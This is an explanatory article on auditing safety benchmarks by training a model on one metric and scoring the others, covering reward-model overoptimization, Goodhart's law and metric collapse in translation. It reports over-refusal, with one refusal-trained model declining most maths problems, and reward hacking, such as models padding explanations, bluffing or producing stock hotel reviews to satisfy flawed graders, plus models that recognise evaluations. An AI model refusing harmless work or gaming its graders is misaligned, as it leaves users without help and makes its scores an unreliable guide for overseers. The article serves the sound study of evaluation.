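# Training on One Safety Metric and Scoring the Others: A Method for Finding Out What Safety Benchmarks Reward

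## How the method works

Companies and researchers judge the safety of AI language models largely by test scores, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests or how often it tells the truth. To find out what one of these tests rewards, a researcher trains a model to do well on it and then measures how the model's scores on other tests change. If a model that has learned to pass a refusal test also stops helping with homework, a model can score well on that test without being able to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

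### What a safety metric consists of

To compute a safety metric, researchers give a model a set of prompts, a grader judges each reply, and a rule turns the judgments into a score. The grader can be a person, a program that looks for phrases like "I'm sorry, but I can't", or another language model following written instructions. The score is usually a simple proportion. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (public test sets that come with a scoring method) and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates.

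A metric's construct is the property its designers want to measure, such as honesty. The metric's name identifies that construct, but the score may not follow it, and the choice of grader alone can change the score greatly. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks that all draw their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers. They collected replies from 13 models and ran every benchmark's grader on the same replies. On the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own grader marked 97.4% of replies unsafe, compared with about 45% for StrongREJECT's grader and about 12% for JailbreakBench's. The ForbiddenQuestions grader marks almost anything that looks like an answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench grader does so only when the reply contains specific harmful detail.

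A benchmark's prompts can also mislead readers about what it measures. In one item from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't settle it. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was more similar to their rankings on the reasoning tests than to those on the other bias tests. A single score can also combine several constructs. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined 81 models' passes and failures on 398 items from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A statistical model with a single underlying "refusal ability" predicted these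 results much worse than statistical models with several underlying abilities.

### The procedure

The studies above examine metrics from the outside, by comparing scores. Training allows an experiment. The steps are:

1. Choose a starting model and a set of metrics, and score the model on all of them.
2. Pick one metric as the target metric and train a copy of the model to score well on it.
3. Score the trained copy on every metric in the set. Those that played no part in the training are the held-out metrics.
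4. Return to the starting model, make the next metric the target, and repeat.

Returning to the starting model matters because a second round of training on top of the first would mix the effects of both targets.

Step 2 is possible because a metric can also serve as a training signal. Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that the reward models that steer training and the metrics that monitor performance have the same task, assessing the quality of outputs. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several replies to a prompt, the metric scores them, and training makes the better-scoring replies more likely. If a metric is too slow to run at every training step, the researcher can score a batch of replies once and train the model to imitate the best (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) or to prefer the best over the worst (direct preference optimization,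 or DPO).

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, took this slower route with measures of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. They define transfer from metric i to metric j as a plain difference:

transfer(i → j) = score on j after training on i − starting model's score on j

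Transfer can be negative. When the target metric and the scored metric are the same, the difference is called the own gain. The results form a transfer matrix with one row per target metric, one column per scored metric, and the own gains on the diagonal.

Rows are comparable only if the training pushed about equally hard in each, so a careful experiment also records the dose, which can be the number of training steps, the size of the own gain, or the distance from the starting model. Distance is usually measured as KL divergence, which is how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Many RL recipes penalize it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026), for example, uses such a penalty to keep the trained model close to the base model. Because almost any extra training may shift some scores, a careful experiment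 also includes a compute-matched baseline, a copy that receives the same amount of training without the target metric.

### An invented transfer matrix

Suppose a model initially scores 60 out of 100 on refusing harmful requests, 80 on answering harmless ones and 50 on honesty. All the numbers in this table are invented, and changes from the starting model are in brackets.

| | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests | Honesty |
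|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| Trained on refusing | 90 (+30) | 65 (−15) | 58 (+8) |
| Trained on answering | 48 (−12) | 95 (+15) | 32 (−18) |
| Trained on honesty | 69 (+9) | 79 (−1) | 75 (+25) |

Training on refusing raises the honesty score by 8 points, and training on honesty raises the refusing score by 9, which suggests that the two benchmarks reward a shared property. Perhaps the harmful requests come with pleading and cover stories, while the honesty prompts feature a user who insists on something false. A model that learns to resist pressure from the user would then score higher on both. The model may also have become more capable in general, a confound that needs its own controls.

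Training a model to refuse lowers its score on answering, and the reverse is also true, with effects of −15 in one direction and −12 in the other. This familiar trade-off usually takes the form of over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Researchers test for over-refusal with benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench, which *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes as containing harmless prompts with risky-sounding language.

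The real effect can be far larger than in the table. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama 3 that seldom refused anything and trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals, plus ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. On three sets of harmful requests, the share the model complied with fell from at least 80% to under 1.5%. But the model also went from refusing none of the school mathematics problems in GSM-8K to refusing 95.75% of them. Xue and colleagues trace over-refusal to harmless wording in the harmful examples, such as "Can you help me", which the model learns to associate with refusing.

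The −18 in the honesty column needs a different explanation. A shortcut, meaning a way to score well without having the property the metric is meant to measure, is more likely than a trade-off between answering and honesty. The bottom row is evidence against a trade-off, because the model trained on honesty became much more honest and lost only one point on answering. If the grader accepts any reply that does not decline, a made-up answer scores as well as a correct one, and bluffing is easier to learn than the correct answers. Reading the replies would show whether the model had learned to bluff.

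The gap between −18 and −1 is also an example of asymmetric transfer, where training on A changes B differently from how training on B changes A. Measured matrices contain such gaps too. In *MEND* (2026), a paper on training image generators, 200 updates on an aesthetic quality score raised it from 5.2 to 9.7, while every other evaluator's score collapsed. Training for as long on PickScore, which predicts which images people prefer, raised the aesthetic score to 6.2 and also raised three other quality scores, although the variety of the images fell by more than half.

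### Unseen items and correlations

Machine-learning researchers routinely hold back some items of a test, train on the rest, and check that the gain carries over to the items they held back. This guards against memorized answers but not against a shortcut that works on every item.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A model that answers "unsafe" every time gets F1 = 2π/(1 + π), where π is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, so this model scores 0.690, better than five of the 21 real models tested. Its score depends only on π, so new records with the same proportion of unsafe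 ones would give the same result. On balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, the same model scores 0.5, no better than random guessing.

Correlating the scores of existing models shows whether models that do well on one metric also do well on another, without any training. Desai and colleagues found this way that models which refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones, which agrees with the trade-off in the invented table. This approach takes much less compute per model and covers many more models. But those models differ in size, training data and developer, and any of these could affect both scores. A correlation also describes the replies that models already give, whereas training can push a model towards replies that were rare in all of them. Two metrics that agree well across existing models may therefore diverge once somebody trains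 on one of them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, makes the general point that optimization can expose a mismatch between a proxy and an independently measured target.

### What "what a metric rewards" can mean

A row of the transfer matrix shows the behaviour that most easily raised the score on the target metric for this model under this training procedure. This is not enough to establish a fact about the metric itself.

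Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation that makes the dependence exact. Take the prompts of a held-out metric and all the replies that the model might give to them. A training step multiplies the probability of each reply by some factor w. Let s be the held-out score of a reply, and let E stand for the average over the model's replies before the step. The average held-out score is then E[s] before the step and E[w·s] after it. Probabilities still sum to one, so E[w] = 1, and therefore

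change in held-out score = E[w·s] − E[w]·E[s] = Cov(w, s)

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait under natural selection. Summed over all the steps of a run, the covariances give the transfer. The equation accounts for changes in the trait but cannot predict which replies will gain probability. It does show that a transfer score depends on the target metric and the training procedure, which shape w, and on the model, which determines which replies are available to gain or lose probability. Soubki and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy setting with 512 prompts and 16 possible replies to each. They kept the reward fixed and varied only how common an unrewarded trait was at the start and how closely it correlated with quality. The trait rose in some settings and fell in others.

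The starting model also affects which behaviour training favours. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), under a common form of RL, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to π × A. Here π is the fraction of replies that show the behaviour, and A is its average advantage, roughly how far its reward exceeds that of other replies to the same prompt. For example, a model might refuse bluntly in 30% of its replies, with an advantage of 0.2, and give a careful partial answer in 1%, with an advantage of 1. The products are 0.06 and 0.01, so the blunt refusal gains weight six times as fast, even though the metric scores the careful answer higher.

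Behaviour that is rare before RL may not become more common during it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on puzzle games in which the winning move was to switch tools after a familiar one had failed. When switching made up one in 23 of the relevant decisions in the models' initial training games, 21 of 30 RL runs learned it. At one in 232 or rarer, none of 90 did. With four to eight times as much RL training, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level learned it. An experimenter who stopped early would have wrongly concluded that the reward did not favour switching. Runs with identical settings could also differ in whether they learned to switch, which is a good reason to repeat each row of a transfer matrix several times.

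The effects of refusal training vary in the same way. When Xue and colleagues applied their recipe to a Qwen2.5 model, refusals of the mathematics problems rose to 30.4%, compared with 95.75% for Llama 3. When they replaced the ordinary instructions with harmless requests worded like the harmful ones, Llama 3 refused 0.99% of the mathematics problems and still complied with no more than 8% of harmful requests. The training algorithm also matters. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a model to refuse in Hausa. After SFT alone, 32% or 45% of the refusals were of high or medium quality, depending on the data. Adding DPO reduced false refusals to 11% and kept refusal of harmful requests at 100%, but about 95% of the refusals were in poor Hausa. A transfer result therefore depends on the metric, the model and the training procedure.

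### Why a held-out metric is not a true score

In some experiments, researchers train a model on an imperfect proxy score while tracking a gold score, which counts as the truth. Audits of safety metrics have no gold score. A held-out honesty test has its own prompts and grader, and both can be wrong. Desai and colleagues note that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated against the constructs they are meant to measure. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of benchmark developers, cites a finding from Yu and colleagues' review that 94% of the 210 benchmarks disclosed uncertainty about their own item labels.

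Errors that two metrics share are the most troublesome. If the same language model grades both and gives higher scores to long, earnest replies, training on one metric will raise the other, and the matrix will appear to reveal a shared property. This worry is realistic because, in the data of Desai and colleagues, whether two benchmarks used a language model as grader predicted their agreement better than whether they tested the same concept. Held-out metrics with different kinds of grader are therefore more useful than additional metrics with the same kind. Even these can fail together if the model recognizes that it is being tested, and OpenAI reports that such awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

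Negative transfer is also hard to interpret. In the invented table, honesty drops by 18 points after training on answering. One explanation is that the model learned to bluff, which would be a fault in the answering metric. Another is that the honesty grader marks down any confident reply, including correct ones, which would be a fault in the honesty metric. The table would look the same in either case.

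## Experiments where the true score is known: reward-model overoptimization

Audits of safety metrics have no gold score, or known true score, but researchers can build an artificial setting in which they define one. When they optimize a model against a proxy for that score, both scores typically rise at first, and then the gold score levels off and falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization.

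### The gold-model experiment

Most of this work concerns reward models. Companies want their chatbots to write replies that people prefer, but asking a person about every reply during training would be slow and expensive. Instead, they ask people to pick the better of two replies to the same prompt, and train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, which is used to train the chatbot. Because it learned from a limited set of comparisons, it is an imperfect proxy for the people who made them.

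Measuring how imperfect it is would take many fresh human judgments at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by putting a model in the place of the people. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and declared its score to be the gold score. The experiment had four steps:

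1. A language model wrote pairs of replies, and the gold model marked the better reply in each pair. This produced 100,000 comparisons.
2. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models on these labels. The smallest had 3 million parameters and the largest 3 billion.
3. They optimized a policy, meaning the language model that writes the replies, against one proxy at a time.
4. They recorded the gold score throughout but never used it to guide the optimization.

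"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" sets the starting policy's average score to 0 and scales the gold score to a standard deviation of 1. The gold score is like a held-out metric that is correct by definition.

### Best-of-n sampling and the two curves

Gao and colleagues optimized the policy in two ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n replies to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the researcher keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't train the policy, but a larger n still means more optimization.

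One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the winning reply was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, a reply about a tornado won, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, the winning answer was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

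To compare doses, Gao and colleagues computed how far best-of-n sampling moves the output distribution from the starting policy's:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is measured in nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the intuition that picking the best of n is roughly like sampling from the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give a divergence of log n. A divergence of 10 nats requires an n of about 60,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely replies, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the model rarely writes the same reply twice.

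With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a controls the initial rise and b controls the later downward bend. Both differ between proxies and between the two methods. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold very close to the starting policy. They chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is stronger support than a good fit alone.

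If a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 in the best-of-n curve, the gold score is 0.8d − 0.2d². Its slope, 0.8 − 0.4d, reaches zero at d = 2, where the score peaks at 0.8. (In general, the peak is at d = a/(2b) and has height a²/(4b).) A d of 2 means a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to an n of about 148. Searching through more replies than that makes the chosen reply worse on average. At d = 4, with n around 24 million, the gold score is back at 0, the same as with no search.

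For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1).

### What affects the peak

As proxy size grew, b fell smoothly for both methods, and the policy reached a higher maximum gold score. More comparisons also helped, although proxies of every size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as many distinct comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not change it.

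Overoptimization was similar in policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started from better replies. The comparison covers only these two sizes, and the models are from 2022.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare doses between optimizers. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n sampling, both to reach its peak gold score and to go past it. Drift unrelated to the reward, such as a change of phrasing that affects neither score, adds to the KL divergence, while a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect on behaviour and add little. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement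 learning reached a higher peak. For a transfer matrix, this suggests using KL divergence to compare checkpoints from one training method, and own gain to compare models trained in different ways on the same target.

When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, it acted like early stopping, because the policy stopped sooner along the same curve of gold score against KL. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

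### Goodhart's law and the regressional formula

The general idea behind these curves is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Scott Garrabrant's essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) distinguishes four mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe simple models of each. Applied to reward models, they are:

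- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the truth plus noise, so the replies with the highest proxy scores are partly good and partly lucky.
- **Extremal.** The proxy works on ordinary replies, but optimization leads to unusual ones where it does not. Longer replies may have been better throughout the reward model's training data, and the policy then writes replies far longer than any of those.
- **Causal.** The proxy relies on a feature that goes with quality but does not produce it. Informative replies tend to be long, but padding a reply does not make it informative.
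- **Adversarial.** An agent with a different goal deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak for this and warned that their curves might break down for stronger ones.

The regressional effect has an exact formula. Let X be a reply's gold score and P = X + Z its proxy score, where Z is noise. Assume that X and Z are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances σ² and τ². We want the expected gold score of a reply whose proxy score is p.

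Set k = σ²/(σ² + τ²) and look at the quantity X − kP. Its covariance with P is

Cov(X − kP, P) = σ² − k(σ² + τ²) = 0

For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so X − kP averages zero whatever the value of P. Therefore

E[X | P = p] = k·p = p·σ²/(σ² + τ²)

If the noise varies as much as the truth, k is one half, and a reply with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1. (If the means are not zero, the same formula applies to distances from the means.)

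The formula explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why the gold score eventually falls. Since k is positive, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, so *Goodhart Taxonomy* advises picking the option with the highest proxy score when only the regressional effect is present. A peak followed by a decline requires either a different kind of noise or a different mechanism.

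Heavy-tailed noise is one possible explanation for overoptimization. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, in which the proxy equals the true goal plus a discrepancy, and finds only a weak effect when the discrepancy is normally distributed. But when the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top proxy scores. Extreme errors are then more common than extreme quality, so a very high proxy score is usually the result of a large error.

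Gao and colleagues attribute the downward bend, b, mostly to the extremal effect, which comes from replies unlike those in the proxy's training data, and the slower initial rise to the regressional effect. This interpretation is reasonable, but their experiment did not separate the mechanisms. The difference matters for extrapolation because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, the extremal effect involves a sharp change in behaviour and is harder to anticipate.

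### Later experiments

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the highest achievable gold gain grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They treat the gold scores of possible replies as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and give no information about any others, so optimization can do no better than find the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of 2M normal draws is at most σ√(2 log 2M) above their mean. Separately, a policy that moves K nats of KL divergence from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K). The lower ceiling applies, so moving much further than log M nats risks overoptimization with little prospect of gain. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000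 raises log M only from 6.4 to 12.6, so with 500 times as much data it is worth allowing only about twice the KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak and log M for 99.0%, a difference too small to choose between them. The square root fit better for the two larger proxies. They selected and reweighted sampled replies but did not train a policy, so the rule remains untested for reinforcement learning.

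Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that, as KL divergence grows, direct preference optimization and related methods deteriorate in a similar way.

In all the gold-model experiments, the "true" score comes from a reward model, which may share errors with the proxies. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used an exact calculation instead. The model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that mattered. The rules are a program with 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute which features mattered. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of several flawed graders.

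One grader gave credit if the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing every feature always meets this condition, and the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. Its proxy score ended at 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Two runs trained on the exact score ended with true scores of 0.838 and 0.905. In all ten replication runs, training on this grader gave a worse true score than training on the exact score, but the size of the gap varied too much to generalize.

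Another grader checked only whether the decision was right. The model got full marks almost immediately, and 137 of the 150 steps then produced no learning signal. The true score barely moved, ending at 0.714. The number of steps can greatly overstate how much a model has trained. In a transfer matrix, this run would look like evidence that training on the target metric has no effect on the held-out one, even though the model had hardly trained.

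In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used an optimizer that rewrote an AI research agent's instructions, without changing the model's weights, to raise a score for well-supported citations. Language models acted as judges. The researchers varied the feedback the optimizer received, then rescored every resulting prompt with one common grader on 120 tasks about new topics. They define the gaming gap as the gain on the optimizer's own grader minus the gain on the common grader.

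| Feedback to the optimizer | Gain on own grader | Gain on common grader | Gaming gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained scores, with comments on each aspect | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.043 |
| Coarse three-level scores, with comments on each aspect | 0.150 | 0.079 | 0.071 |
| A single overall number | 0.040 | −0.021 | 0.061 |

A fourth version, which scored each answer three times, had a gap of 0.049. The evidence is weak for Lumer and colleagues' conclusion that crude graders lead to more gaming. They ran each configuration only twice, and in their main experiment, three runs with identical settings produced gaps from 0.034 to 0.160, a wider range than across the whole table. The gap also subtracts a gain on one scale from a gain on another. The coarse grader had the largest gap, but it produced the prompts that did best on the common grader, so choosing a target metric by its gaming gap alone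 would have ruled out the one with the best transfer.

The most likely cause of the gaps is the regressional effect. The optimizer chose among several prompts by their scores on just 24 tasks, graded by a noisy judge, and a prompt chosen this way usually scores highest partly by luck. Memorization, the more obvious explanation, seems less likely. Nearly half of the winning prompt in Lumer and colleagues' main experiment was a list of memorized answers to training questions, but the prompt gained only 0.090 on those questions, about the same as its 0.079 gain on new topics and far less than its 0.202 gain on the tasks used to select it.

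### Plotting transfer as a curve

Each entry in a transfer matrix comes from a model at one dose, and the gold-score curves show that a single dose can be misleading. The table below applies the best-of-n formula to two invented proxies. Proxy A has the coefficients from the worked example (a = 0.8, b = 0.2). Under proxy B (a = 0.6, b = 0.1), the gold score rises more slowly at first, but its curve bends less.

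| d | KL (nats) | n | Gold score with proxy A | Gold score with proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | about 148 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.0 | 0.8 |

An experimenter who stopped at d = 1 would prefer A, and one who stopped at d = 3 would prefer B. At d = 2, A and B tie. Even for A alone, a gold score of 0.6 could mean either that more optimization would help or that there has already been too much.

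A researcher can test smaller doses without separate training runs, because training passes through them on its way to the largest. They can save copies of the model at intervals, score each copy on every held-out metric and plot the scores against the dose. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a model they trained to answer medical questions. A language model graded the answers against a rubric, a checklist of points that a good answer should contain. With a weak grader, the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak grader's own scores were still at or near their highest at the end, so they didn't reveal the decline. A single measurement at step 450 would have shown positive transfer and missed the decline too. With a stronger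 grader, the HealthBench score was still rising at the last checkpoint.

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a recurring pattern in such training runs, in which the reward climbs while other evaluations peak and then decline. Some translation metrics collapse far more sharply when researchers train on them. Unequal amounts of training on A and B can also make transfer from A to B look different from transfer from B to A, even when the underlying curves are alike.

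### Auditing without a gold score

A held-out safety score may fall because the metric is flawed rather than because the replies have become worse, so the peak of a held-out curve may not be where real quality peaks. Gao and colleagues did not have this problem, because a lower gold score in their experiments meant worse replies by definition.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests a partial substitute, which is to optimize one proxy and use a second one, with independent errors, to estimate the true value. The regressional formula shows how much depends on that independence. Let the held-out score be Q = X + W, where W is its own noise, again normal with mean zero and independent of X. If W is also independent of the target metric's noise Z, then E[Q | P = p] = k·p, exactly the expected true gain. If the two kinds of noise have covariance c, the same derivation gives

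E[Q | P = p] = p·(σ² + c)/(σ² + τ²)

With σ² = τ² = 1 and c = 0.5, a gain of 2 on the target metric comes with an expected gain of 1.5 on the held-out metric and a true gain of 1. Two metrics graded by the same language model could easily have errors that overlap this much. Without a gold score, nobody can measure c directly.

Mahmoud and colleagues had no gold score either, so they used a panel of three strong models from different companies. At each checkpoint, they took the rubric points that the weak grader had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three models rejected. In the medical runs, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

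The panel had so far used the same rubric as the graders, but Mahmoud and colleagues also asked judges to compare answers without a rubric. Even when the model had been trained with the stronger grader, judges with the rubric preferred it to the starting model, while judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The study had no gold score to settle which judges were right.

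## Audits that trained on the measure itself: translation metrics and visual benchmarks

Machine translation researchers were filling in transfer matrices by 2010. They had several competing metrics, a standard way to train a system towards any of them, and people who could judge the translations.

Most translation metrics compare a system's output with a reference translation written by a person. BLEU counts the short word sequences they share, TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, and METEOR also gives credit for synonyms. Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, trained Chinese-to-English and Arabic-to-English systems on each of these metrics and several variants, then scored every system on all of them. Systems did well on metrics similar to the one they were trained on and often badly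 on the rest. Output from the Chinese-to-English system trained on METEOR needed about 85 edits per 100 reference words, compared with 71 for the system trained on TER.

TER agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did, yet people tended to prefer the output of systems trained on BLEU. A metric's agreement with human judgments of existing translations was therefore a poor guide to its value as a training target. Training adjusted only 14 or 16 weights in these systems, which left little room to exploit a metric's flaws.

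### BLEURT and the hotel review

Later translation systems were neural networks with millions of weights, and so were many of the metrics. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained such systems on six metrics: BLEU; BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by meaning; BARTScore, which uses the probability a language model gives a text; and BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, which are networks trained to predict human ratings.

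Their method was minimum risk training. For a source sentence x with reference y, the system proposes 12 candidate translations. The metric scores each candidate ŷ, and a high score becomes a low loss Δ(ŷ, y). The risk is the average loss, weighted by how probable the system considers each candidate:

risk = Σ P(ŷ | x) · Δ(ŷ, y)

Training lowers the total risk over all sentences by moving probability towards candidates with low loss. Suppose two candidates have losses of 0.2 and 0.6 and probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The risk is 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5. If training swaps the probabilities, the risk falls to 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. The calculation needs only the metric's scores, so any metric can be the target.

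Yan and colleagues first trained a system in the ordinary way on 4.3 million English–German sentence pairs. They then trained a copy on each metric and kept the version that scored highest on it. The table shows most of their English-to-German matrix, as percentage changes from the starting system. A fall of more than 100% means a score went from positive to negative. The table uses the version of UniTE that compares the translation only with the reference.

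| Target metric | Steps | BLEU | BERTScore | BARTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BERTScore | 100 | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +0.7 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
| BARTScore | 1,950 | −100.0 | −176.8 | +92.2 | −79.8 | −574.4 | −397.1 |
| BLEURT | 5,750 | −100.0 | −107.5 | −20.3 | +15.0 | −435.0 | −423.1 |
| COMET | 550 | −14.8 | −3.0 | −0.9 | +1.7 | +13.4 | +10.9 |
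| UniTE | 400 | −31.7 | −11.5 | −3.1 | −0.4 | +2.7 | +19.1 |

Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT by 15% and wiped out the BLEU score. For 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences, the system produced one of two almost identical German hotel reviews praising the location and the staff. BLEURT scored the review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." The training data contained many hotel reviews, so such sentences were easy for the system to produce. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT scores them highly because its own training data came from similar sources. The German-to-English system trained on BARTScore often just repeated "Mallorca!"

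Yan and colleagues chose the starting system by its BLEU score, and further training on BLEU never improved that score. The "trained" system in the BLEU row is therefore the starting system, which is why the row contains zeros. Without a gain in BLEU, there is no transfer to other metrics to measure, so the zeros don't show that BLEU is a harmless target.

The other rows come from very different amounts of training, since the target metric peaked after 100 steps for BERTScore and 5,750 for BLEURT. Early in the BLEURT run, before the collapse, COMET and UniTE rose while BLEU and BERTScore fell. An experimenter who stopped there and checked only COMET and UniTE would have recorded positive transfer.

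When the systems translated into English from German, Chinese or Finnish, training on BLEURT raised COMET and UniTE and lowered BLEU by about 7% at most. Those runs reached their best BLEURT score within 550 steps, so the difference from English-to-German may be due to the shorter training as much as the language.

Yan and colleagues also report that every pair of metrics was positively correlated. They calculated those correlations for translation into English, where training on BLEURT did little damage, so the result may not conflict with the matrix. For translation out of English they give only one correlation, 0.82 between BLEURT and BERTScore, which is harder to reconcile with a run in which BLEURT rose by 15% and BERTScore fell by 107%. The correlation may pool the runs for all the target metrics. BLEURT and BERTScore collapsed together when the target was BARTScore, and a few large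 joint falls can produce a high correlation between two metrics even if they move in opposite directions when one of them is the target.

Combining metrics prevented the collapse. To detect repeated output, Yan and colleagues calculated the entropy of the translations, which reaches its maximum of log₂ 3,003 = 11.55 bits when all 3,003 are different. The system trained on BLEURT alone had an entropy of 6.58 bits, while those trained on BLEURT plus BERTScore or BLEURT plus COMET reached the maximum. Training on BLEURT plus BERTScore also raised COMET and UniTE scores, although neither metric was part of the training target.

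### Held-out metrics with the same flaws

Yan and colleagues point out that a target metric may be flawed even if optimizing it raises all the others, because the metrics may share an undiscovered defect. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) had already asked how risky it is to optimize one metric and evaluate on a related one. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) used human ratings to answer that question in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*.

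They selected translations instead of training a system. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro generated 128 translations of each sentence, and they used a target metric to choose one. For metrics that need no reference, this is best-of-n sampling with n = 128, a dose of at most 3.9 nats. For metrics that need one, they used the candidates themselves as references and chose the candidate with the best average score against the whole set, a method called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model writes the most probable next word each time.

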